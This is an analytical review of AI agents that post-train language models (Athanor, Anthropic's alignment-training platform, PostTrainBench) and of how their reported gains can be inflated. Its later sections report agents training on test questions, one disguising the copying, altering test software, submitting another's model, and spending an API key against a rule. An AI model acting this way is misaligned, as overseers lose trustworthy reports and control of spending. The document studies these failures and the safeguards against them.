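| Development test | Base model | Starter code | The team's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 9.2 | 6.2 | 37.2 |
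| Logic | 11.0 | 13.1 | 63.4 |
| Programming | 22.3 | 20.9 | 47.1 |
| General knowledge | 15.3 | 54.6 | 65.1 |
| Instruction following | 38.9 | 72.5 | 84.8 |
| Household tasks | 0.0 | 51.3 | 98.9 |

Nearly all of the starter code's gain came from the last three tests. Much of the rise in the general knowledge score probably came from the base model learning to give its answer in the right form, as happened on the multiple-choice tests in other experiments. The starter code made the model slightly worse at maths and programming.

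The agents' own choices therefore made the difference on the three hardest subjects, where a better answer format can't explain a rise from 13% to 63%. But 41% understates the contribution of the supplied code, because the agents also used the GRPO and merging programs in the later stages.

### The winning recipe

All four agents did some of the training that produced the submitted model. For each stage, the table gives the best development score among the earlier models it was built from. The GPU-hours cover the training steps that Zhou and colleagues listed.

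| Stage | Score | Gain | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 16.1 | | |
| SFT | 49.7 | +33.6 | 185 |
| GRPO | 61.7 | +12.0 | 306 |
| Merging and extrapolation | 65.5 | +3.8 | 0 |
| Self-distillation and final averaging | 66.1 | +0.6 | 149 |

For SFT, each agent built its own mixture of roughly 300,000 to 600,000 examples and made one pass through it. Agent 3's model scored 49.7. The agent then read the answers that had hit the token limit and found that in many of them the model had repeated the same text until it ran out of tokens. This happened in 238 of the 292 unfinished answers on the logic test.

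GRPO did not fix this at first. Most of the tests used greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most likely token, and after 25 steps the greedy answers looped as often as before. GRPO can only discourage answers that turn up in training, where the model sampled its tokens at random. Random sampling usually breaks a loop early, so loops hardly ever appeared.

Agent 3 stopped the run and changed the training program so that each answer had a one-in-four chance of being generated by greedy decoding. About 90% of groups of eight answers would then include at least one greedy answer (1 − 0.75⁸). A looping answer gets a reward of 0, so it has a negative advantage whenever another answer to the same question is correct. Loops in the training job's own small test fell from 86 to 18 within 20 steps, and the full development score reached 57.3 after 40 steps. The other three agents copied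 the change within hours.

Agent 3 rebuilt its set of training problems at the same time, so the new decoding may not account for all of the 7.6-point gain. Part of the gain came from repairing a fault that rarely appears with random sampling. But the final model scored even higher when Zhou and colleagues switched from greedy decoding to sampling, so the improvement wasn't limited to the test's decoding setting.

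An agent can make a change like this only if it can access the training loop. It could do that on Tinker, but on Prime Intellect's Lab the configuration file would need to offer a setting for the change.

The next stage needed no training. Agent 4 averaged three agents' GRPO models, counting its own twice as heavily as the other two, and the result scored 63.3. Agent 3 then extrapolated, which means moving every weight further in the direction that training had already taken it:

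new weights = base + f · (merged − base)

If a weight was 1.00 in the base model and 1.10 in the merged one, an f of 1.2 makes it 1.12. With f at 1.2, the average score over four evaluations was 64.0. Agent 4 adopted the idea with better models and an f of 1.3, and scored 65.5. But raising f from 1.1 to 1.3 lowered the general-knowledge score from 66.8 to 63.8.

In self-distillation, the agents sampled four answers to each training problem from their own model and trained it on the shortest correct one. They hoped that shorter reasoning would leave fewer logic puzzles unfinished. Self-distillation raised the score of Agent 3's extrapolated model by 1.0 point, but four rounds across the team did not reduce the share of unfinished puzzles. Before the first round, 17.4% of the logic answers hit the length limit, compared with 17.5% to 18.9% in the four final submissions. The model rarely solved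 the large puzzles, so it had few correct answers to learn from. Agent 3 had also limited its RL training to puzzles with 16 cells or fewer, although the test included larger ones.

The listed training steps total about 640 GPU-hours, roughly a fifth of what the campaign used. At $3.49 per GPU-hour, someone who already knew the recipe could repeat them for about $2,200, plus the cost of testing and of fine-tuning one model missing from the list. Most of the remaining GPU-hours went to finding the recipe. Early gains in that search were much cheaper than later ones. The best score reached about 50 after $1,100 and about 60 after $2,400, while the last six points cost about $8,000.

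### Old methods and one dataset

Zhou and colleagues concluded that the agents recombined known methods rather than inventing new ones. Researchers had already published SFT, GRPO, weight averaging, extrapolation and training on a model's own correct answers. The agents chose the order, the data and the proportions, and wrote the self-distillation programs. Agent 3's use of greedy answers comes closest to a new idea. It was good research, because the agent found the cause of a problem, predicted what would fix it and wrote the code in one turn.

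The agents experimented far less with data. Within the first hour, all four chose AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled, a public collection of long worked solutions, as their main source. It made up between 76% and 87% of the public data in each agent's first mixture. The platform offered 447 datasets, of which the agents looked at 43 and used 27. None of them compared this collection with another while holding everything else equal. Lim and colleagues had found that agents rarely change their strategy, which was true of these four agents' main data source but not of their methods, since they tried several.

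Agent 3 saw the danger at hour 36, when it noted that every fine-tuned model on the team came from the same collection. It trained a new line of models on reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 instead, but these got stuck at about 55 when the team's best was near 62. Mixing one into the main line lowered the logic score, and the agent gave up on the approach. That was reasonable, but one attempt with less tuning than the main line is weak evidence of what the other data could have achieved.

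The agents used "no teacher model" only in the sense that they never called a stronger model themselves. The publishers of AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled had used one to write the dataset's solutions, so the agents' model learned from a stronger model indirectly. Alibaba similarly trained its small Qwen3 models to imitate its larger ones, so comparing the agents' model with Alibaba's is fair. The result is weaker evidence about whether agents could train a model better than the best existing ones, because nobody could supply a dataset written by a stronger model.

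The agents checked their data unevenly. Each read between 30 and 70 samples in the first six hours, much more than the agents in Wang and colleagues' experiments usually did. They threw out 1,093 examples that the scoring program could not grade, and repaired a filter that had treated every logic puzzle as a duplicate. But they rarely checked whether the answers were right. One agent noticed that some answers looked "like noise" and planned a filter to remove them, but never ran it.

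The agents sometimes used a quick check to avoid a bad training run. Agent 2 had written a program that solved logic puzzles step by step and trained a model on 6,900 of its solutions, which lowered the logic score from about 49 to 27. At hour 95, Agent 1 considered training on short solutions to large puzzles, but first counted how many its model had produced. Of the 157 puzzles of one large size that the model had solved, only three had a correct answer of less than 8,000 tokens, so Agent 1 dropped the idea without using a GPU.

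### Four agents become a team

For the first 15 hours, the agents mostly worked alone. They read one another's files 37 times but wrote no notes for teammates and used none of their checkpoints. At hour 15.8, the operator told them that the team's submission would count toward the result, a rule missing from their instructions. An agent loaded a teammate's checkpoint 56 seconds later. From hour 21, every new record came from a model that combined several agents' training.

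The message contained no research advice, but it may have raised the score by several points. The best model from a single agent's training scored 61.7, and the later gains came from merging models across the team and training the merged models further. We don't know whether the agents would have started sharing without the message, or what a single agent with all 32 GPUs would have scored. Zhou and colleagues ran only one campaign, and the four submissions are too closely related to count as repeats.

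Working together also made the agents more alike. By the fourth day all of them were refining variants of one model, and in the last two days none of the steps that led to the submission added new data. Zhou and colleagues think this is why progress slowed. The operator ended the campaign at 104 hours, 40 hours before the extended limit, because the best score had risen by less than a point in a day.

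### Was execution the bottleneck?

Zhou and colleagues argue that today's agents are already good enough at engineering and research to fine-tune models, and that the difficulty of running experiments had hidden this ability. They see a lack of varied ideas as the clearest remaining limit once a platform handles execution.

The agents' use of time fits this view. They spent 87% of each session waiting for jobs to finish, and the four agents together spent only 15 hours reasoning. GPUs sat idle waiting for their agents for less than 1% of the GPU-hours. Only 26 of 500 jobs failed, and when the cloud provider took back three of the four servers, the agents continued on new ones from their saved records. In PostTrainBench, Opus 4.5 lost more than half its time to one oversized training run, which would make research at this pace impossible.

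The campaign doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the platform, because nobody ran the same four agents on the same GPUs without it. Earlier agents used weaker models and had far less computing power. The campaign used about 300 times the GPU time that PostTrainBench allows for one model. Newer agents, more GPUs and better tools could each explain much of the improvement.

Zhou and colleagues had also improved the platform after each earlier campaign, by reading the agents' records for slow steps, confusing commands and repeated workarounds. That helps explain why only 41 of the agents' 2,611 platform commands failed. It also weakens the claim that the agents had all the engineering ability they needed, because people had already removed obstacles that earlier agents ran into.

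This objection is only partly right. Most of the improvements saved labour, and an agent with a different plan could have used the same four commands. Zhou and colleagues had also removed guidance from earlier versions, which required agents to fill in a form for each recipe and get approval for each experiment. These steps hindered stronger agents more than they helped. Unlike agents using AutoTrainess or TrainExplorer, the agents in this campaign got no skills and no list of methods to try. The starter programs did provide guidance, however, since a generator for logic puzzles and a tool for replaying ALFWorld games are strong hints about which data to use.

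Before Athanor, another system had also taken a large model through several rounds of training without a person. *A-Evolve-Training*, by Shi, He and colleagues, reported that their system at Amazon had trained a 30-billion-parameter Nvidia model over several weeks. It scored 0.86 in a public reasoning contest, against 0.87 for the best human entry, and placed eighth of about 4,000. The Athanor result differs because a single raw base model had to improve at six different skills.

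### Agents that train models to behave better

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, Anthropic, August 2026) describes a second platform, where agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in open-weight models, such as deception, flattering the user and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly wrote a training program, ran it for about 30 minutes on one H200 GPU and sent the new model to a separate program for scoring.

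This platform gave the agents more help with research than Athanor did. Four other agents first surveyed the published methods. The five research agents then posted their results to a shared forum, and a monitoring agent had to approve each training program before it ran. The agents could not use answers written by a stronger model.

For each test, the score is the share of the gap to a perfect result that training closed:

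share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

The total score is the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each of three to five tests. A model that closes 80%, 40% and 10% of the gap on three tests scores ∛(0.8 × 0.4 × 0.1) = 32%, compared with an ordinary average of 43%. A model that does not improve on one of the tests gets a total of zero, so the agents could not score well by improving only on the easiest test.

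According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the behaviour. For all ten behaviours, the best-scoring method also worked on a test the agents had never seen. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while six human proposals averaged 20%. Anthropic also put the agents' best method 20% above the best human proposal, which suggests that the human proposal closed between 60% and just over 70%. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the researchers had up to eight hours to write down an idea and couldn't test or revise it, while the agents' result was the highest of about 150 attempts.

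A fairer test of whether human ideas help compared 30 runs in which the agents started from a researcher's proposal with 30 in which they chose their own direction. Both groups had similar final scores. As in the Athanor campaign, the agents soon settled on one approach. On the flattery task, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own unflattering answers, an approach already common in the literature.

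One experiment bears directly on how much freedom a training platform should give an agent. The agents tried to reduce flattery in a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model under four sets of rules:

| What the agents could use | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| SFT on unaltered public data | 6.0% |
| SFT on any data, including the model's own answers | 4.5% |
| The same, plus a loss that matches a frozen copy's probabilities | 18.7% |
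| Any method | 26.4% |

For example, the frozen copy can be given the question without the user's opinion, while the model in training gets both and learns to answer as the copy does. This one addition improved results far more than complete freedom over the data did. There was only one run under each set of rules, and the scores come from the tests that the agents were optimizing for, but the gap between 4.5% and 18.7% is large. An agent using a service that offers only SFT could not have tried the better methods.

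Anthropic's claim that the fixes did not degrade the models' capabilities is too strong. Scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell for all ten models, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The platform rejected a model only if its score fell by clearly more than chance would explain, which took a drop of about 11 to 13 points. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but if the ten results were independent, all ten scores would fall by chance only about once in a thousand times.

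More computing power did not prevent progress from stalling. In a longer run, 12 agents with eight H100s each spent a week on a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, using about five times the GPU-hours of the Athanor campaign. The agents found their best acceptable version 80 hours before the end, and none of the next 112 submissions replaced it. Some versions scored higher, but the platform rejected them all because they refused too many harmless requests.

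The most ambitious test used an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 that had been through some but not most of Anthropic's alignment training. The agent was a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, which could choose only the training data. It tried more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap in a simulated audit of the ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Anthropic called this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal procedure. But Sonnet had chosen its data by repeatedly running the same kind of audit, and Anthropic's full training has to cover much more than ten behaviours.

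## Whether the reported gains are real

In the Athanor campaign, the agents couldn't reach the program that scored their models. Elsewhere, the agent that trains a model can usually run the test as often as it likes, choose which version to submit and write up the result. Its score can then rise by more than the model has improved, for any of four reasons:

- Noise: a model gets lucky on a small test, or the agent picks the luckiest of several versions.
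- Answer format: the model learns to write answers that the scoring program can read, but it doesn't get better at the task.
- Contamination: the training data contain test questions or close copies of them.
- Substitution: the agent submits a model that someone else trained.

Noise and format learning break no rules, so they can inflate the score of an agent that follows every instruction.

### Picking the luckiest checkpoint

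Suppose an agent saves eight checkpoints, and training has changed nothing: in the long run each would answer 30% of questions correctly, just like the untrained model. The agent tests each one on 50 questions. Each score has a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 50) = 6.5 percentage points, and the highest of eight independent scores is on average 1.42 standard errors above the true value. The best checkpoint will therefore score about

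30% + 1.42 × 6.5% = 39%

which looks like a gain of nine points. Longer tests reduce the problem:

| Questions in the test | Standard error | Average score of the best of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.5 points | 39.2% |
| 164, as in HumanEval | 3.6 points | 35.1% |
| 1,319, as in GSM8K | 1.3 points | 31.8% |

Checkpoints from one run tend to fail the same questions, so picking the best one inflates the score by less than it would if their scores were independent. If half of the variation is common to all eight checkpoints, the nine-point inflation shrinks to about six and a half. Still, on HumanEval, picking the best of eight equally good checkpoints with independent scores would add five points, more than the six-problem gain (about 3.7 points) in Hugging Face's Codex tutorial.

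AIME is worse because it has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points. If eight checkpoints each have a 1-in-30 chance of solving any given problem, they will solve one problem each on average. But there is a 91% chance that the best of them will solve at least two, which would let an agent report that it had doubled the score.

Lim and colleagues found that when GPT-5.2 trained Qwen3-1.7B for HumanEval, it was misled by its quick tests on 20 to 50 problems, which overstated how well the model did on the full set. On GSM8K, the untrained model scored 16.0% on 50 questions in one run and 12.4% on all 1,319 in another.

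Retesting the chosen checkpoint removes some of the luck from its score. For the 23 checkpoints that the Athanor agents retested, Zhou and colleagues found that the first score was too high by 0.4 points on average and 1.1 at most. The effect was small partly because the six development tests have 3,826 questions and games in total. But the agents retested on the same questions, which corrects only for luck in how the model generates its answers. A checkpoint that happens to suit those questions will score too high again unless it is tested on new ones.

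### More readable answers

When a scoring program counts every unreadable answer as wrong,

score = share of readable answers × accuracy on those answers

If 20% of a model's answers are readable and 60% of those are right, the model scores 12%. If training raises the readable share to 95% but accuracy on readable answers falls to 55%, the score rises to 52%. The customer has a more usable model, but the 40-point gain is not evidence that it learned any maths or programming.

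One way to check a reported gain is to give the untrained model a few worked examples in the prompt. When Rank and colleagues did this with Qwen3-4B, it scored 67.7% on HumanEval. In a side experiment by Lim and colleagues, GPT-5.2 had up to ten hours to train the same base model and raised its score on 150 of the HumanEval problems from 42.0% to 68.7%. That gain is far too large to be luck, but adding examples to the prompt produced about the same score without any training. The comparison is only approximate because the two teams used different test settings.

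By contrast, Gemma-3-4B scored 0.5% on HumanEval with examples in the prompt, while the version that Opus 4.5 trained solved 37.3% of 150 problems. Training clearly did something that the examples did not, but the examples may have failed to get Gemma to use the right format, so 0.5% is only a lower limit on what it could do before training.

Looking only at readable answers can also mislead. The Athanor team's model scored 76.4% on the logic answers it finished before running out of tokens, not far below the official instruct model's 81.0%. But those answers were mostly for smaller puzzles, and Zhou and colleagues found that doubling the token limit did not raise the model's score, which suggests that the limit was not the main problem.

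### Test questions in the training data

PostTrainBench agents may look at the test questions but may not train on them. In an audit of agents added to the benchmark later, Rank and colleagues found 23 cases of apparent contamination across five agents. Some agents trained directly on the test, some copied its questions into their own training examples, and some wrote new examples to match specific questions the model had failed. One agent used a public dataset containing problems derived from HumanEval.

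Claude Opus 4.6 received 12 of the 23 flags, in 84 jobs. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro received none. Because Opus 4.6 also had the highest score, Rank and colleagues argue that more capable agents are better at finding ways around the rules.

The counts don't support that argument very well. Opus 4.6 ran three sets of 28 jobs, while Kimi K2.5, with an average score of only 10.3%, ran one. Kimi K2.5 broke the rules on four tests, so at least four of its 28 jobs (14%) were affected. The rate for Opus 4.6 is also 14%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and no recorded violations.

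Opus 4.6 had only 12 jobs on HumanEval, and eight of its flags were on that test. If each flag was for a separate job, two-thirds of its HumanEval jobs broke the rules. Jobs that break the rules get the untrained model's score, so the agent's HumanEval average of 24.7% is hard to interpret. If eight jobs got roughly the untrained average of 12.8%, the other four must have averaged about 48%, higher than any agent's published average on that test in March.

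None of the flagged Opus 4.6 jobs used SmolLM3 as the base model. Rank and colleagues suggest that agents may cheat selectively, depending on how trainable a model seems. But the pattern could easily be a coincidence. If the 12 flags had fallen at random among the 84 jobs, there would be about a 9% chance that at least one of the four base models had no flags.

### Newer models

Contamination continued with later models. Lim and colleagues left Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5 out of their August 2026 experiments because of contamination and erratic results. They did not say which problem affected which Opus model, but they described six Fable 5 runs in more detail.

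Some of those runs involved contamination, and some involved changes to the official test program. The scores also varied widely. On GSM8K, one run ended at 34.9% and the other at 2.0%. In one AIME run, the final model scored 13.3% on Fable 5's own test, equivalent to four of 30 problems, but solved none on the official test.

Lim and colleagues did not say how many violations there were or identify all the runs that had them. Their report is good evidence that the problem persists in newer models, but it can't show whether the problem has become more common. HumanEval, where Opus 4.6 had most of its PostTrainBench flags, was also one of the three tests in their main experiments with that model.

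### Mistakes, forgotten rules and deliberate violations

Some contamination looks like an honest mistake. The public copy of BFCL, the function-calling test, has a section labelled "train" that contains the test questions. GPT-5.1 Codex Max often failed to notice this, and Rank and colleagues found violations with three of the four base models. The label gave the agent good reason to think training on that section was allowed, and the agent also wrote reminders to itself to avoid contamination, but the resulting scores are still invalid.

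GPT-5.1 Codex Max also broke a rule it had acknowledged. Some PostTrainBench tests use an OpenAI model to grade answers, so the agent has a key to OpenAI's paid service. A note in the test program forbids any other use of the key. About two and a half hours into a job on creative writing, the agent wrote that it could not use the service to generate training data and would look for open datasets instead. Several training runs then produced garbled text. Around hour seven, the agent used the key to generate training examples, without mentioning the rule again.

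Rank and colleagues think the note had probably dropped out of the agent's context, the text that its model can read at one time. That is plausible after so many hours, but the log doesn't prove it. The agent spent someone else's money without permission, but unlike contamination, this violation might still have produced a sound score, because examples from a stronger model can really improve a smaller one.

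Other cases are much harder to explain as confusion, because the agent's own code shows that it recognized the material as test questions. MiniMax M2.5 trained on all 448 GPQA questions and wrote in its code that it was repeating them to overfit to the test. Opus 4.6 copied test questions into its training data and labeled them as test questions in a comment. In another case, it tried to disguise the copying.

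The audit found only one substitution, which was just as clear. Kimi K2.5's attempts to fine-tune Qwen3-1.7B had all produced garbage, so it submitted Alibaba's official instruct model and explained this in its script. Such a substitution can produce an impressive result, but anyone who suspects it can check whether the submitted weights exactly match the public ones.

Agents sometimes disclosed a violation or avoided one. Gemini 3 Pro got around the benchmark's fixed prompt format in one job and reported this in its final message. In another job, Claude noticed that the official instruct model was good at function calling, but reread its instructions and went back to the base model. In early trials with simpler prompts, Codex had altered the test software to raise its score and Claude had downloaded an instruct model. Rank and colleagues responded by stating the rules more explicitly and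 adding an automated judge.

### Errors by the judge

The judge is also a coding agent, running OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex. It reads the code from each job and gives separate verdicts on the data and the models. Rank and colleagues acknowledge that it can produce both false positives and false negatives.

False alarms are likely because the judge has instructions to treat a case as contamination if it can't tell whether the training data overlap with the test. It could flag an agent that used a large public dataset without documenting its contents, even if the dataset was clean. The judge could also miss contamination because it looks mainly at code, and a script that downloads 200,000 programming problems looks the same whether or not a few of them come from HumanEval. The true number of contaminated jobs could therefore be above or below 23.

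Some flags also depend on how contamination is defined. Rank and colleagues count it as contamination when an agent studies the test questions its model failed and writes training examples aimed at those failures. Fastino's Pioneer Agent has standing rules to do much the same, and AutoTrainess instructs agents to read wrong answers and fix the weaknesses they find. Engineers do this too, and it is a sensible way to improve a model. But if the final score comes from the same questions, nobody can tell whether the model learned the skill or just those cases. Using a separate final test would settle most of these disputes.

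### Athanor's protections

In Athanor, Zhou and colleagues put the agents inside a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer, and ran a fixed copy of the scoring program outside it. This separation would have blocked the changes to test software that occurred in early PostTrainBench trials and in Fable 5's runs.

The platform filtered the training data by breaking each test question into every sequence of 13 consecutive words and removing any training example that contained at least half of them. The filter would still catch a copy of a 40-word question with one word changed, because the change alters at most 13 of the question's 28 sequences. It can miss a question that someone has thoroughly reworded or translated, and it doesn't check questions of fewer than 13 words. It removed 40,113 of about 384 million rows, or roughly one in 9,600.

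The strongest protection was a set of tests the agents did not know about. They had no reason to look for its questions and could not choose a checkpoint that happened to do well on them. Their model closed 99% of the gap to the official instruct model on the visible tests and 97% on the hidden ones, so little of the gain could have come from memorizing questions.

After the campaign, Zhou and colleagues scanned all the text that had entered the agents' sessions and found no hidden test questions. They also tried to scan the 108 datasets that the agents had built for the submitted model. They scanned 61 in full and found them clean, but 30 had been lost with the servers' local disks and 17 were too large or slow to scan completely. The remaining 47 came from filtered public data, generated puzzles and the agents' own models, so serious contamination is unlikely, though the audit can't rule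 it out.

The household game came closer to a leak. A public dataset that the agents used included expert solutions to the two kinds of task in the hidden test. The supplied program could use a solution only by replaying it in the game, and it didn't have the games for those tasks, so it dropped all 1,346 of those solutions.

### Checking the form of the data but not the answers

A clean dataset can still contain wrong answers, which the Athanor agents rarely looked for. Zhou and colleagues found that each agent ran at least six checks on the content of its data or on how the scoring program graded it. But one conversion program marked solutions as verified without comparing them with the expected answers. The agents also looked at fewer examples over time, and the researchers counted only 2 to 12 excerpts per agent after the first six hours. These counts are minimums because the search may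 have missed some of the data that the agents displayed.

In GRPO, the effect of a wrong answer key depends on the model's answers. If none of eight attempts matches the key, the model learns nothing from that problem. If two attempts give the key's wrong answer, each gets an advantage of +1.73, and training makes that mistake more likely. Fastino's experiment shows that this kind of fault matters, because filtering out spoiled maths problems raised the trained model's score by about eight points.

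Wrong training answers make the model worse, which should lower its score on a sound test. The risk of an inflated score is greater when the agent also builds the test, as in the Inkling and calendar demonstrations, because the same unchecked mistake can then affect both the training and the score.

### What the training services offer

Customers of managed training services must arrange most of these protections themselves. According to Thinking Machines' *What is Tinker?*, the user writes the evaluations. Hugging Face Jobs runs whatever test script the customer supplies, and on Lab the reward comes from the customer's own environment. An agent that does the customer's part therefore usually controls the test.

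The services do offer ways to limit what an agent can spend or change, and records that help a person check its work:

| | Hugging Face Jobs | Tinker | Lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a run | Requires a positive credit balance | Requires a balance or an enterprise agreement | Shows the GPU type and hourly rate at launch |
| Limit on a run | Time limit | Set in the customer's training loop | Number of steps in the configuration file |
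| Access | Tokens for particular models; company controls on who can run jobs | Separate roles for managing, training and using models | Login through the command-line program |
| Records | Job logs | Base model and training run behind each checkpoint | Rewards and individual answers |

On Hugging Face Jobs, the time limit caps the cost of each job. Even on the $40-an-hour machine, a job can cost at most $20 under the default 30-minute limit, or $120 under a three-hour limit. The time limit doesn't cap a project's total cost, because the agent may set the limit itself and can submit many jobs. Hugging Face also lets customers cancel a job early, and administrators on its Enterprise plans can restrict who runs jobs at the organization's expense.

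The login token matters as much as the budget, because a training script can do whatever its token allows. In an example from Hugging Face, the user passes a token into the training job. The Claude Code tutorial calls for a token with write access. Hugging Face's *User access tokens* describes a safer option, a fine-grained token that works only for chosen resources, such as one model. An agent with such a token could upload its result but could not overwrite the customer's other models.

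Tinker has more detailed permissions. Thinking Machines issues an access key through its website, and according to its *Data Model & Permissions*, the same restrictions apply to the website and to code. A Project Member can train models and save checkpoints but can't delete them, so an agent in that role can't remove its failed runs from the record. The agent should work in a project that a person created, because whoever creates a project becomes its manager. If the agent's code doesn't name a project, its work goes into a default project that everyone in the organization can normally read and write. A customer can also set up a separate organization for the agent, with its own bill and no access to other data.

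Prime Intellect's Lab has fewer settings to configure at launch but shows the customer more during the run. It displays the rewards and the model's individual answers as they arrive, so a person can see whether a rising reward comes from better answers or from exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. Stopping the run releases the GPUs and ends the hourly charge. Prime Intellect also charges for storing the records of these answers.

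On any of the three services, a customer can keep a set of test questions away from the agent, which is Athanor's most important protection. Tinker makes this fairly easy. Once the agent has finished, a person can copy its checkpoint into a project that the agent can't open and test it there. The copy is independent of the original, so nothing the agent does later can change the model being tested. The project records also show the checkpoint's base model, which would expose a substitution like Kimi K2.5's. They don't include the training data, so anyone checking for contamination has to make the agent save every dataset it uses.
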